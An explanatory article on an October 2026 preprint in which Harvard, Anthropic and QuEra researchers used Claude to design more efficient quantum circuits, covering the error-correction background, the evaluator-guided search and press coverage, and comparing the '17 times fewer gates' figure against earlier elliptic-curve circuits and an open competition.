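# Reactions to the October 2026 quantum circuit preprint by Anthropic, Harvard and QuEra researchers

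## What the October 2026 preprint reported

On 15 October 2026, four researchers posted the preprint *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026). They had used an AI model, Claude Mythos 5, to design quantum circuits, the step-by-step programs that a quantum computer runs. The model was given eight design tasks from numerical computation, chemistry, optimisation, quantum simulation and number theory. In seven of them, the new circuit needed fewer quantum bits than the state of the art and fewer Toffoli gates, the operation that accounts for most of the resources such circuits use. In the eighth, an arithmetic operation called modular inversion, the search produced a new kind of circuit. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, published a post for general readers, *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026),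 on 16 October.

News outlets, quantum-industry newsletters, security commentators and other researchers responded to the preprint, some within days. The commentary soon extended beyond circuit design to encryption and the commercial race to build quantum computers. To judge it, readers need to know something about what the four researchers counted, and how anyone can count the resources a program would need on a machine that does not yet exist.

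The preprint has four authors. Andi Gu, the first author, led the work as part of Anthropic's STEM Fellows Program and is also affiliated with the Harvard Quantum Initiative and Harvard's physics department. Alek Kemeny, a quantum physicist at Anthropic, mentored Gu and lists no other affiliation. Susanne Yelin and Mikhail Lukin have the same two Harvard affiliations as Gu. Lukin is also the only author affiliated with QuEra Computing, a Boston company that builds quantum computers out of single atoms. Calling the preprint "an Anthropic and QuEra project" therefore leaves out Harvard, to which three of the four authors belong, and suggests a partnership between the two companies that the author list does not show. The circuits were not run on a QuEra machine or any other. 林 (2026), in *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？*, a report for the Taiwanese site yam News, correctly describes the results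 as circuit designs and resource estimates, meaning calculations of what an algorithm would need.

### Physical qubits, logical qubits and the expensive gate

An ordinary bit holds either 0 or 1, while a quantum bit, or qubit, can hold a combination of the two, called a superposition. A register of $n$ qubits can hold a superposition of all $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, each with a numerical weight called its amplitude. Amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel, and the steps of a quantum algorithm are chosen so that the amplitudes of wrong answers mostly cancel.

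Engineers build physical qubits from single atoms, superconducting circuits or particles of light, and all of these are prone to error. *Quantum error correction gets real* (Preskill, 2026), slides for a Nobel Symposium talk by the Caltech physicist John Preskill, describes how to protect information by spreading it across many physical qubits. Together they encode a "logical" qubit in a highly entangled state, in which no single physical qubit can be fully described on its own. Noise that affects only a few physical qubits cannot destroy the encoded information.

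The qubits in Gu and colleagues' circuits are logical qubits. In a recent experiment, the computer maker Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase ran an optimisation algorithm on 12 logical qubits made from 97 physical ones, or about eight physical qubits for each logical one, according to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026). The experimenters did not establish that the whole computation was protected against faults. A long computation needs far lower error rates than that run did, which usually requires many more physical qubits per logical qubit. Anthropic says the machines built so far have hundreds to thousands of qubits.

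Error correction also determines which operations need the most resources. Some gates can act on a logical qubit by acting on each of its physical qubits separately, which keeps a single fault from spreading. Bryan Eastin and Emanuel Knill proved in 2009 that no error-correcting code allows this for every gate a general-purpose quantum computer needs. The remaining gates need specially prepared "magic states". The machine has to make and verify each state beforehand, and as Preskill notes, each can be used only once.

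The Toffoli gate is among the more resource-intensive gates in the codes that most designs assume. It acts on three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the logical AND of the other two, and AND and simple bit flips are enough to build any arithmetic operation. Toffoli gates therefore account for most of the resources needed by a circuit that adds, multiplies or looks things up in tables.

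### Why a quantum circuit has to clean up after itself

Gu and colleagues begin with two restrictions that separate these circuits from ordinary programs. A quantum circuit cannot choose its next step based on an intermediate result, as an ordinary program can, because its input may be a superposition in which that result has many values at once. The designer must therefore use one fixed sequence of gates that covers every case, and every branch adds gates even if only a few inputs need it.

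The second restriction is that a quantum computer can only take reversible steps before measurement, so a circuit cannot overwrite or discard a temporary value. It has to uncompute the value, which means returning the qubit that held it to its starting state.

For example, suppose a circuit must flip a result qubit $r$ when three input qubits $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all 1. One Toffoli gate writes "$a$ AND $b$" into a scratch qubit $t$, and a second flips $r$ if $t$ and $c$ are both 1. Because $t$ still holds "$a$ AND $b$", the circuit then repeats the first Toffoli to set $t$ back to 0. In total, the circuit uses five qubits and three Toffolis, one of which is needed only to clear $t$.

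The algorithm would fail if its leftover scratch bits were not cleared. Amplitudes cancel only when two branches of the superposition reach exactly the same final state, so a difference in one scratch bit prevents cancellation even if the branches agree on the answer. 林 compares the leftover bits to the rough working for a sum, which one has to put away by the rules once the answer is written down. Storing these bits takes up qubits, and clearing them requires gates.

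There is a cheaper way to clean up, and Khattar, Rubin and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations*, a paper from Google Quantum AI, set out how it works. The machine measures the scratch qubit in a way that reveals nothing about the value it held, obtains a random bit $m$, and resets the qubit to 0. If the scratch qubit held $f(x)$ when the other qubits held $x$, the effect is

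$$|x\rangle|f(x)\rangle \;\rightarrow\; (-1)^{m\cdot f(x)}\,|x\rangle|0\rangle .$$

When $m=0$, the uncomputation is complete. When $m=1$, every branch with $f(x)=1$ has gained a minus sign, a phase error that the circuit must remove. For an AND of two bits, the circuit can do this by applying a single gate, less demanding than a Toffoli, to those two bits. In the example above, this measurement-based uncomputation replaces the last Toffoli, reducing the Toffoli count from three to two.

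Gu and colleagues ran a search that minimised the Toffoli–qubit product, which is the number of Toffoli gates multiplied by the largest number of logical qubits in use at any moment. The toy circuit scores 15 with the plain method and 10 with the measured one. Halving the gates lowers the score as much as halving the qubits does. That weighting is wrong for a machine with few qubits and plenty of time, and 林 reports that Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the right score depends on the hardware and the application.

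### Costing a circuit without a quantum computer

A circuit is a list of gates, so a short program can count its Toffoli gates and find the peak number of qubits. These counts are only useful if the circuit computes the right thing, which is very hard to check for quantum circuits in general. A classical simulation has to track an amplitude for every bit string, or about a trillion numbers for 40 qubits. Khattar and colleagues put the practical limit at roughly 40 qubits.

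Arithmetic circuits avoid the limit because none of their operations splits a single string of bits into several. A Toffoli gate turns one string into one other string, and a phase gate changes only the string's phase. Measurement-based uncomputation, as the formula shows, does much the same as a phase gate but adds a reset. A simulator that starts from an ordinary input therefore needs to store only one bit for each qubit, any recorded measurement results and a running phase, and its work grows in proportion to the number of gates. Khattar and colleagues call circuits of this type "kickmix" circuits. On one processor core, their software built an 86-million-gate example in under five seconds and ran 102,400 test inputs through a decoder in 150 seconds. The evaluator in the Harvard–Anthropic work, a separate program that tests each proposed circuit, relies on the same property. 林 found in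 the public code that it tracks a set of bits and a sign through each sampled run.

Testing the circuit on ordinary inputs is enough, even though it will later have to work on superpositions, because quantum operations are linear. If the circuit treats each string correctly, including the phase and scratch qubits, it also treats their combinations correctly. If it fails on a few strings, the resulting error is bounded. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the circuit fails on an input drawn with the same weights as in the algorithm. Khattar and colleagues prove that the output state is then within a trace distance of $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the correct one, so the probability of any later measurement result is off by at most that amount. For a circuit that fails on one in 10,000 inputs, the bound is 0.02.

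The condition about weights is easy to overlook, but a test on uniformly random inputs gives little assurance about an algorithm that concentrates its amplitude on unusual inputs. The method also covers only the parts of an algorithm made of these gates. It works well because those parts, such as integer arithmetic, table lookups and decoders, often account for most of the resources an algorithm needs.

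### One round of the search

Gu and colleagues point out that existing programs for optimising circuits automatically typically apply only rewrites known to preserve the circuit's function, which confines them to variations on the starting design. In their own framework, the language model may propose any circuit, and the evaluator rejects those that do not work.

In each round, the model works from a plain-language specification of the task's inputs, required outputs, accuracy and permitted failure rate. It writes a Python program that generates a complete circuit. The evaluator runs that circuit on test inputs and checks the output bits, the phase and whether every scratch qubit has returned to 0. A circuit fails if any of these is wrong. The evaluator then counts the resources the circuit uses and sends back the errors and the score, and the model revises its program or starts a different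 one. The search pursues several approaches in parallel and keeps the useful candidates, which is why Gu and colleagues call the framework evolutionary.

In *53 часа на задачу, над которой ученые бились годами*, an article on the Russian security site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) reports that people did not intervene in these ordinary cycles, though the researchers set the starting conditions and sometimes asked for a wider search. The run on elliptic-curve arithmetic lasted 53 hours.

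Gu and colleagues call the evaluator "independent" only in the sense that it is separate from the model that proposes the circuits. It is still the research team's own program and enforces the team's own rules.

### The eight tasks

Křelina covered the preprint in *Anthropic navrhuje kvantové obvody, rekordní opravy kvantových chyb, korekce v reálném čase*, a news round-up on the Czech site Lupa.cz. Citing the trade publication Quantum Computing Report, Křelina wrote that a combined measure of qubits and computation length fell by factors of about 4 to more than 9,100 across the eight tasks, compared with known reference designs. Both the Toffoli count and the qubit count fell in every task except the one built on modular inversion, which is one of the three tasks in the table.

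| Task | Earlier design | New design | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder for Hermitian codes | About 190,000 qubits | Under 2,400 qubits, with far fewer Toffolis | Křelina |
| Reed–Solomon decoder for the optimisation algorithm DQI | Built on the extended Euclidean algorithm | About 12 times fewer gates in the costliest part | Antipov |
| Elliptic-curve point addition, with modular inversion | Several designs, no single baseline | 4,006,673 Toffolis and 935 qubits in one version | 林 |

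The headline factors measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the tasks. The range from about 4 to more than 9,100 is for qubits and length of computation combined, while the factor of 12 for the Reed–Solomon decoder is for gates in one part of the circuit. For the Hermitian decoder, the qubit count alone fell about 79-fold. The Toffoli count also fell, so the product of the two must have fallen by more than that.

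The source of the reductions is better documented for two of the tasks, and in both cases it goes back to the restrictions described earlier. Decoded quantum interferometry (DQI) turns certain optimisation problems into the problem of decoding an error-correcting code, in this case a Reed–Solomon code. (This code is part of the problem being solved and does not protect the qubits.) The earlier circuit used the extended Euclidean algorithm, in which the sequence of steps depends on the data. This is harmless on an ordinary computer, but a quantum circuit cannot branch, so it has to accommodate every possible sequence. The new circuit uses the Berlekamp–Massey algorithm, which repeats steps of the same kind a fixed number of times. Both algorithms are standard in classical coding theory, so the gain came from recognising which one suits reversible hardware and then making further changes to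 the circuit.

One of those changes saves qubits by letting the circuit fail occasionally. A circuit that must never fail has to reserve space for the worst case, however rare. Antipov writes that Claude simulated the decoder 403 million times and found that room for one exceptional intermediate value was nearly always enough. The circuit reserves 19 qubits for that value instead of the hundreds the worst case would require. About one run in 10,000 needs more room and fails, which the specification allowed. Whether a user would accept that rate depends on how many times the full algorithm calls the decoder.

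Gu and colleagues report a new architecture for modular inversion, the equivalent of division in arithmetic that wraps round at a fixed value. Modulo 7, for instance, the inverse of 3 is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15 leaves a remainder of 1. Inversion is the most resource-intensive part of point addition, the basic operation on an elliptic curve, which a quantum attack on elliptic-curve cryptography would repeat many times. In 2019, Daniel Bernstein and Bo-Yin Yang published a classical inversion method that takes a fixed amount of time and proceeds by small steps known as divsteps. At each step, the numbers determine which of several branches the method takes. The obvious way to make this reversible is to record every choice so that the circuit can undo it later, but the record takes up qubits, so divsteps had looked impractical for reversible integer arithmetic.

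The new circuit computes some of the past choices from the numbers still in its registers, so it does not have to store every choice. Antipov says that the first rules for doing this worked only in small examples, and that Claude then derived algebraic relations that gave a general formula. Reconstruction requires additional gates. According to 林, the implementation reconstructs the branches that take few gates to recover and records the others. Changing which branches are reconstructed produces a family of circuits, some with fewer qubits and some with fewer gates. The public task file therefore does not specify a single earlier circuit to beat, and the figure the press reported most widely, 17 times fewer gates, depends on which earlier circuit is used for comparison.

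Křelina notes that across the tasks, the savings came more from new algorithmic structures than from trimming individual gates. In another example, swaps replace conditional arithmetic by routing data to where a fixed operation will act on it. If the baselines are sound, this matters more than the size of any one saving, because a structural idea can carry over to other circuits, unlike most local trims.

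### What Anthropic said the results mean

Gu and colleagues end the preprint's abstract by writing that the results "open the door" to using language models guided by an evaluator to design new algorithmic structures for quantum computers. The abstract contains no forecast about hardware.

Anthropic went further in the opening paragraph of its post, writing that designs like these sharply cut the hardware requirements of useful applications, so practical machines "could arrive sooner than previously anticipated." The reasoning is that if a useful algorithm needs fewer logical qubits and fewer Toffolis, a smaller and less reliable machine can run it, and engineers will presumably build that machine earlier.

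How much earlier depends partly on the improved circuit's share of the whole algorithm. If a subroutine accounts for 90 per cent of an algorithm's Toffoli gates and a new circuit cuts that number by a factor of 12, the algorithm's total falls by a factor of just under six, because the unchanged tenth now makes up more than half of what remains. Gu and colleagues chose their tasks with this in mind, reasoning that a small set of subroutines accounts for most of the resources needed in many practical problems. It also depends on the hardware. As Antipov observes, qubits still lose their state to noise, and a practical machine will need error correction, fast decoders and complex control electronics, none of which a better circuit provides.

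## Who covered the preprint and what they led with

林, Antipov and Křelina all wrote about the preprint within about ten days of its release, and none repeated Anthropic's suggestion that practical quantum computers could arrive sooner. They focused on the circuits, how much smaller these were than earlier ones, and their design by a language model.

Anthropic published its post at 17:29 UTC on 16 October, and the Spanish technology site WWWhat's New published an article the next day. yam News published 林's report about 35 hours after the post, and SecurityLab published Antipov's about 57 hours after it. Křelina's round-up appeared around 25 October on Lupa.cz, a Czech site about the internet that produces the round-up with the blog Qubits.cz. Eurasia Review, a news and commentary site, also discussed the preprint in an argument about the commercial quantum race.

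| Date (2026) | Outlet | Kind of outlet | Lead or main subject | Sources used and limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October | WWWhat's New, Spain | Technology news site | The figure of 17 times fewer gates | Had found no independent expert assessment |
| 18 October | yam News, Taiwan (林) | General news portal | How the new circuit saves on "scratch work" | Preprint, company post, public code and earlier research; no hardware test |
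| 19 October | SecurityLab, Russia (Antipov) | Security news site | Cost of breaking cryptography cut 17-fold | Preprint and company post; hardware problems remain |
| About 25 October | Lupa.cz and Qubits.cz, Czechia (Křelina) | Quantum news round-up | Anthropic designs quantum circuits | Quantum Computing Report; no limits stated |

### One preprint, several headline figures

In their abstract, Gu and colleagues describe the improvement with phrases such as "significantly reduce" and "substantially improves" but give no figure for its size. Anyone who wanted a number for a headline had to choose one from the results, and their choices varied widely.

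Anthropic's summary was fairly restrained, describing the improvement as "an order of magnitude or more" in some cases. SecurityLab used a factor of 17, which applies to one version of the elliptic-curve circuit. Quantum Computing Report, the trade publication that Křelina relied on, led with resource requirements "up to 9100x" lower. 林 put no factor in the headline and gave the gate and qubit counts of a single circuit in the article.

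These figures do not contradict one another, because they describe different tasks and quantities. But readers of different headlines would form very different ideas of the work. "Up to 9,100" is the least informative figure. It is the largest of eight results, the smallest of which is about 4, so it does not show what happened in a typical task. Křelina printed both ends of the range, which is a better summary and hardly longer.

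### What the Czech round-up put beside it

Křelina gave the preprint one paragraph, the third item under the heading "Quantum computers". Křelina wrote that language models had designed and improved whole implementations of quantum procedures by themselves, instead of the usual tuning by hand, while a classical simulator kept evaluating the results. The paragraph ends with Křelina's judgement that part of the future improvement in quantum algorithms may come from automated searches for new constructions and not only from more powerful hardware.

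The two items above it are both about hardware. In the first, researchers from Rutgers University, IBM and other institutions controlled up to 100 qubits on a 156-qubit IBM processor by measuring and resetting qubits during the computation. They used nearly 5,000 two-qubit operations and nearly as many measurements and resets. When they intervened often enough, they could suppress the system's chaotic behaviour and bring it into a controlled state, as theory had predicted. An error-corrected computer will have to measure qubits, choose corrections and apply them in much the same way throughout a long computation.

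The second item is a record from Quantinuum. The company reported a logical fidelity of 99.9995 per cent, or about five uncorrected errors in a million operations, on its Helios processor, which uses trapped ions as qubits. That was ten times better than its result from the month before. Each time the company strengthened the error-correcting code by one step, the remaining errors fell by a factor of about 12. Quantinuum also said this performance already matches the target for Apollo, the fault-tolerant machine it expects to release by 2029.

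Křelina does not connect the Quantinuum result with the preprint, but a rough calculation can relate the two. The elliptic-curve circuit that 林 describes has about four million Toffoli gates. If each gate failed at the rate Quantinuum reported, a single run would average about 20 errors and would almost never finish without one. The real number would probably be higher, since a Toffoli gate usually takes several operations and idle qubits also pick up errors. Reducing the average to one error in ten runs would require an error rate 200 times lower. Three more steps of the code would be enough if each kept cutting errors twelvefold, though every step uses more physical qubits.

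By the same calculation, a circuit with a tenth of the gates can tolerate an error rate about ten times higher for the same chance of success. Better circuits and better error correction therefore help with the same problem, and Křelina's closing judgement is reasonable as long as "not only" is taken literally. Quantinuum's tenfold gain in one month shows that hardware is also improving while people and models improve the algorithms.

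Křelina's placement of the item could mislead readers into thinking the new circuits have been run on a quantum processor. It appears under "Quantum computers", straight after two experiments on working processors, and Křelina never mentions that nobody has run the circuits on one. The only clue is a reference to a classical simulator. The preprint would have fitted under the round-up's separate heading for quantum software and algorithms, where Křelina covered qBraid OS, a system for running quantum computing services, and a virtual machine from Postquant Labs that gives different kinds of quantum and classical computers a common programming environment.

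### The rest of the quantum trade press

Quantum Computing Report covered the preprint in an article that Křelina linked to. The article's title credits Harvard, Anthropic and QuEra, in that order, which matches the author list better than most other coverage does.

Searches turned up no article on the preprint from The Quantum Insider, another trade publication. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because the same searches missed the Quantum Computing Report article. Křelina linked the two hardware items and two software items around the preprint to Quantum Insider stories dated 19 to 21 October, but linked the preprint elsewhere. Křelina may have found nothing on it in The Quantum Insider, or may have preferred the other article.

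The Quantum Insider covered QuEra's use of Claude in *QuEra Uses Anthropic AI Agent to Automate Critical Quantum Computer Process*, an article about an earlier, separate project. QuEra reported that Claude had developed software to restore a critical laser system in a quantum computer within seconds of a fault. In 700 timed trials covering seven types of fault, the software recovered the system 695 times and never falsely reported a recovery. QuEra said this could reduce the need for specialists at customers' sites as machines grow larger.

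The two projects are easy to confuse because both involve Claude and QuEra. In the laser project, QuEra used Claude to keep its machines running. The preprint contains designs for machines that nobody has built, and its only link to QuEra is Mikhail Lukin's affiliation. Citing "QuEra's work with Claude" as evidence that the new circuits run on hardware confuses the two projects.

By early November, the trade press was covering a more fundamental result. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, reported a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which the startup Physical Superintelligence obtained with a non-public Anthropic model. The theorem establishes that a quantum computer can need exponentially fewer reads of its input than a classical one only if the problem has some structure to exploit. This limits where certain large quantum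 speedups can exist, a question that Gu and colleagues' circuits do not address. Their circuits make known quantum algorithms less demanding to run.

The 21 November issue of Quantum.world's daily digest does not include the preprint among its five main stories, which is unsurprising for a daily five weeks after the preprint appeared. One of the five covers a related project by a Harvard-led collaboration, which had received $12 million in federal funds to design error-correcting codes and decoders with AI for particular scientific workloads. The collaboration planned to test them on quantum hardware, which has not yet been done with Gu and colleagues' circuits.

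### Who read the paper

林 examined the sources most closely. The article ends with a dated list that includes the first version of the preprint, Anthropic's post, the 2019 paper by Bernstein and Yang and one specific version of the public code, so readers can open the same files. 林 attributes the 53-hour figure to the company and takes the circuit's size from the results file. The story also has a local connection, since Bo-Yin Yang works at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy.

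Antipov links to both the preprint and the post, and attributes the 53-hour figure to the post. Most of the other details have no attribution, so readers can't tell which came from the preprint and which from Anthropic's account of it. This matters most for the claim about autonomy. Anthropic wrote in its summary that Claude had been "working largely on its own", but the preprint's abstract has no equivalent phrase. Antipov writes in the first sentence that Claude redesigned the circuits independently, then adds two paragraphs later that researchers had set the starting conditions and sometimes asked for a wider search.

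Křelina links to neither document. The round-up summarizes Quantum Computing Report's summary, and caveats tend to get lost at each such step. This may be why it is the only one of the three that states no limits, although a paragraph in a weekly-style digest also leaves little room for them.

### Outside experts

WWWhat's New wrote on 17 October, one day after the company's post, that it had found no independent expert assessment of the work. A specialist would have needed time to read the preprint, inspect the code and decide whether the earlier circuits were fair comparisons.

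The later articles by 林, Antipov and Křelina quote no one from outside the project, and searches found no other news article that does. Those searches were far from complete and may have missed an expert's view published in a newspaper or on a specialist site. The articles found give readers only the researchers' account, the company's account and whatever the reporter could work out alone.

Of the three, only 林 offered readers a way to check anything for themselves. 林 suggests that someone who knows Python and some quantum computing could start with a single task from the public code, compare its inputs, answers, required accuracy and permitted failures, and then rerun the evaluator. An ordinary computer is enough to get started, but repeating the whole search requires many calls to an AI model and much more computing power.

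Rerunning the evaluator would show that the published circuits pass the researchers' tests, but not that the tests are strict enough or that nobody had already published a better circuit. An outside specialist's opinion would have been most useful to the press on those last two points.

### Headlines and the articles beneath them

yam News ran 林's article under a headline that asks how Claude's new circuits save on the scratch work of a calculation. The article answers that question, and by the end of its first paragraph 林 has told readers that the results are designs and estimates.

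SecurityLab's headline is much stronger than its article. According to the headline, Claude cut the cost of breaking cryptography 17-fold, and scientists had struggled with the problem for years. In Antipov's text, the 17 is a reduction in gates for one version of one operation. Antipov explains why the older approach used too many qubits but doesn't describe anyone's years of work on it. The line under the headline, "403 million checks for 19 qubits", refers to a different task, the Reed–Solomon decoder. A reader who stopped there could easily assume that Claude had run 403 million tests on a method of breaking codes. SecurityLab also published the article in Spanish.

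Lupa.cz's headline has a smaller fault. It begins "Anthropic designs quantum circuits", although Křelina's paragraph names Harvard researchers first, then Anthropic and QuEra. The other two reporters also gave incomplete credits. 林 names Harvard and Anthropic and refers to the rest as "other institutions". Antipov's text for SecurityLab mentions no university or company, only Claude and unnamed researchers.

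## What "17 times fewer gates" compares

The figure of 17 comes from comparing two circuits that add points on an elliptic curve. A version of Claude's design uses 4,006,673 Toffoli gates and 935 logical qubits, while the circuit by Luo and colleagues (2026) uses about 70 million Toffoli gates and 838 qubits. The ratio of the gate counts is about 17.5, but Claude's circuit needs 12 per cent more qubits. Other researchers had already published circuits with fewer gates than either.

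Anthropic wrote that Claude's designs "improve on the best published circuits". Whether that is true for this task depends on what "best" means when there are two quantities to minimize.

### When one circuit beats another

Suppose design A needs $T_A$ Toffoli gates and $Q_A$ qubits, and design B needs $T_B$ and $Q_B$. A beats B outright, or "dominates" it, if

$$T_A \le T_B \quad\text{and}\quad Q_A \le Q_B,$$

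with at least one of the two strictly smaller. If A has fewer gates but B has fewer qubits, neither dominates, and the better choice depends on the machine. The designs that no other design dominates make up what engineers call the Pareto frontier.

A frontier usually contains several designs, so there may be no single best published circuit. A new design that dominates none of them can still be valuable if it offers a new combination of gate and qubit counts. In the other seven tasks, Gu and colleagues report reductions in both counts relative to the state of the art, which meets the stricter test of dominance. The elliptic-curve circuit meets only the weaker test of offering a new combination.

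### How divsteps finds an inverse

To add two points $(x_1,y_1)$ and $(x_2,y_2)$ on an elliptic curve, one first finds the slope of the line through them:

$$\lambda = \frac{y_2-y_1}{x_2-x_1}.$$

The arithmetic wraps round at a prime number $p$, so to divide by $x_2-x_1$, the circuit multiplies by its inverse. With $p=7$, for example, dividing by 3 means multiplying by 5. For a prime with 256 binary digits, finding the inverse takes hundreds of rounds of calculation.

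Bernstein and Yang's divsteps method works on two integers, $f$ and $g$, and a counter, $\delta$. To invert 3 modulo 7, it starts with $f=7$, $g=3$ and $\delta=1$. In each round it applies one of three rules:

- Halve: if $g$ is even, replace $g$ with $g/2$ and add 1 to $\delta$.
- Add: if $g$ is odd and $\delta$ is 0 or less, replace $g$ with $(g+f)/2$ and add 1 to $\delta$.
- Swap: if $g$ is odd and $\delta$ is positive, replace $f$ with the old $g$, replace $g$ with $(g-f)/2$ using the old values, and replace $\delta$ with $1-\delta$.

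When $g$ reaches 0, $f$ is either 1 or −1. Throughout, the method also tracks a multiplier that, times the input, equals $f$ modulo 7. For the input 3, the calculation ends with $f=-1$ and a multiplier of 2, since 2 × 3 = 6, which is −1 modulo 7. Changing the sign of both sides gives −2 × 3 = 1 modulo 7, and −2 is the same as 5 modulo 7.

This works very well on an ordinary computer. libsecp256k1, a cryptographic library that Bitcoin software uses, computes its modular inverses this way. It is harder in a quantum circuit, because the circuit must later run the same steps backwards to clear its scratch qubits.

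### Why it seemed to need a stored history

Two small calculations show the problem. The table follows divsteps modulo 7 for the inputs 3 and 1.

| Round | Input 3: rule | $\delta,\ f,\ g$ | Input 1: rule | $\delta,\ f,\ g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1, 7, 3 | – | 1, 7, 1 |
| 1 | Swap | 0, 3, −2 | Swap | 0, 1, −3 |
| 2 | Halve | 1, 3, −1 | Add | 1, 1, −1 |
| 3 | Swap | 0, −1, −2 | Swap | 0, −1, −1 |
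| 4 | Halve | 1, −1, −1 | Add | 1, −1, −1 |
| 5 | Swap | 0, −1, 0 | Swap | 0, −1, 0 |

After round 4, the two calculations have the same three numbers, but the last step was halving in one and adding in the other. A circuit that kept only those numbers would not have enough information to determine which rule to reverse.

A stored history would be long. 林 found in the public documentation that Claude's circuit runs 533 rounds. Even at one bit per round, a full record would take 533 qubits, more than half of the 935 the whole circuit uses. (For some rare inputs 533 rounds are too few. A circuit that handled every input would need up to 590, so accepting occasional failures saves about a tenth of the rounds.)

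However, the counter alone is sometimes enough to recover the choice. If $\delta$ is 2 or more after a round, the rule must have been halving, since the other two rules never leave $\delta$ above 1. In other cases, the information is still elsewhere in the machine. After round 4 in the table, the tracked multiple of the input is 2 in one calculation and 6 in the other, so the full set of numbers still differs.

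The information survives, but extracting it can take many gates. A circuit could work out the original input from the tracked multiple and $f$, then rerun the first rounds, but that would require another inversion, which is the operation the circuit is meant to perform. The algebraic relations that Antipov describes gave Claude a rule for recovering some of the choices with fewer gates. The circuit stores only the remaining choices, so it gets down to 935 qubits without the very high gate count of Luo and colleagues' design.

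### Three circuits side by side

Including a third circuit changes the comparison. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026), published in June, describes a design with about 1.9 million Toffoli gates and 1,446 qubits. Gu and colleagues' search minimised the product of these two counts.

| Design | Toffoli gates | Logical qubits | Toffoli–qubit product |
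|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | About 70 million | 838 | About 58.7 billion |
| Claude, in Gu and colleagues | 4,006,673 | 935 | 3.75 billion |
| Schrottenloher | About 1.9 million | 1,446 | About 2.75 billion |

Each design in the table uses more qubits and fewer gates than the one above it, so none of the three is better on both counts. The 17-fold figure compares Claude's circuit with Luo and colleagues' design, which uses the fewest qubits. Claude's circuit uses 35 per cent fewer qubits than Schrottenloher's, which was published four months earlier, but more than twice as many gates. The search scored circuits by multiplying qubits by gates, and this version of Claude's circuit scores about 36 per cent higher than Schrottenloher's, which is worse.

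Some sources give the size of Luo and colleagues' circuit as 835 qubits instead of 838, but Claude's circuit has 12 per cent more qubits in either case.

The 17-fold figure is still informative because it reflects an unusually large reduction in gates for each added qubit. Claude's design uses 97 more qubits than Luo and colleagues' and about 66 million fewer Toffolis, or some 680,000 fewer for each extra qubit. Schrottenloher's uses 511 more qubits than Claude's and about 2.1 million fewer Toffolis, or some 4,100 fewer for each. An engineer who could spare a few qubits beyond 838 would gain a great deal by moving from Luo and colleagues' design to Claude's, but going on to Schrottenloher's is worthwhile only if qubits are fairly plentiful.

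If a machine had room for a point-addition circuit of 1,000 logical qubits, only two of these three circuits would fit, Claude's and Luo and colleagues', and the full factor of 17 would apply. With room for 1,500 qubits, Schrottenloher's would also fit, and it would use fewer than half as many gates as Claude's. With room for only 900, Claude's would not fit.

The comparison also depends on the choice of score. If qubits were scarcer than time, an engineer might square the qubit count before multiplying, and Claude's design would then score about 12 per cent better than Schrottenloher's. But the search targeted the plain product, and an earlier circuit had a lower one.

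### The objection from WWWhat's New

WWWhat's New raised this objection in its article of 17 October. It pointed out that the figure of 17 comes from a comparison with the earlier design that had the fewest qubits, and that Schrottenloher's design had a lower product than Claude's. No other article discussed so far examines the choice of baseline in this way.

The objection is sound, but it applies more to how the number is used than to the preprint's main claim. Gu and colleagues say in their abstract that the new architecture "substantially improves the Toffoli–qubit trade-off for modular inversion". They give no improvement factor for this task, which is consistent with the public task file's lack of a single baseline. A claim about the trade-off suits a circuit that adds a point to the frontier, and the large drop in gates for 97 extra qubits supports it.

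Readers learned of the figure through Anthropic's post, which, according to WWWhat's New, reported 12 per cent more qubits and 17 times fewer gates. Antipov's first paragraph also gave both figures and identified the baseline as the most compact earlier design. SecurityLab's headline left out the extra qubits and the baseline.

Stating that Claude beat "the most compact earlier design" on gates does not entirely solve the problem, because readers could reasonably assume that this design was also the leading one. It led only on qubits, and it achieved that by using about 37 times as many gates as Schrottenloher's. Cutting gates by a large factor is much easier from such a high starting count.

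### Lower scores from an open competition

Schrottenloher's circuit did not have the lowest published product either. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which more than 100 people and their AI agents tried to minimise the same product for a point-addition circuit. An automatic evaluator checked each entry, and participants could build on one another's published circuits. The starting circuit scored 10.75 billion. By 26 July 2026 participants had reached 1.496 billion, with 1,151 qubits and 1,299,453 Toffolis, and a later entry reached 1.259 billion, with 1,321 qubits and 952,707 Toffolis.

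Claude's circuit scored 3.75 billion, and the later entry scored about a third of that. Long and colleagues posted their paper in September, the month before the preprint.

The competition circuits also handle the stored history differently. Most of the successful designs use a variant of Euclid's algorithm that records its choices and replays them later, and participants found ways to compress that record. Storing the choices compactly has produced lower products than recovering them, but with more qubits than Claude's 935.

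Long and colleagues are careful about what such numbers prove. Their best circuits score well below Schrottenloher's and a Google circuit with a reported product of 2.993 billion, but they decline to claim formal dominance over either because the designs differ in their interfaces and counting rules. (Google has not released its circuit. It supplied a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a claim about the circuit without seeing it. This means that the circuit belongs to the state of the art but is not, strictly, a published one.)

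The interface alone can change the result considerably. In the competition, one of the two points was classical data, known before the circuit ran. In the attack people usually have in mind, the circuit has to select that point in superposition. Long and colleagues built a version of their July circuit that does this with 1,162 qubits and 1,684,161 Toffolis. The gate count rose by 30 per cent, and the product of qubits and gates rose to about 1.96 billion, which is still only slightly more than half the figure for Claude's circuit.

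A fair comparison also has to count gates by the same rule for both designs. The Toffoli gate is a good unit in one respect, since engineers can build it exactly from the lower-level gates of an error-corrected machine, as *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) explains. But a circuit that measures some of its qubits may carry out certain Toffolis only when the measurements give certain results. The competition counted the average number carried out, which can be lower than the number written in the circuit.

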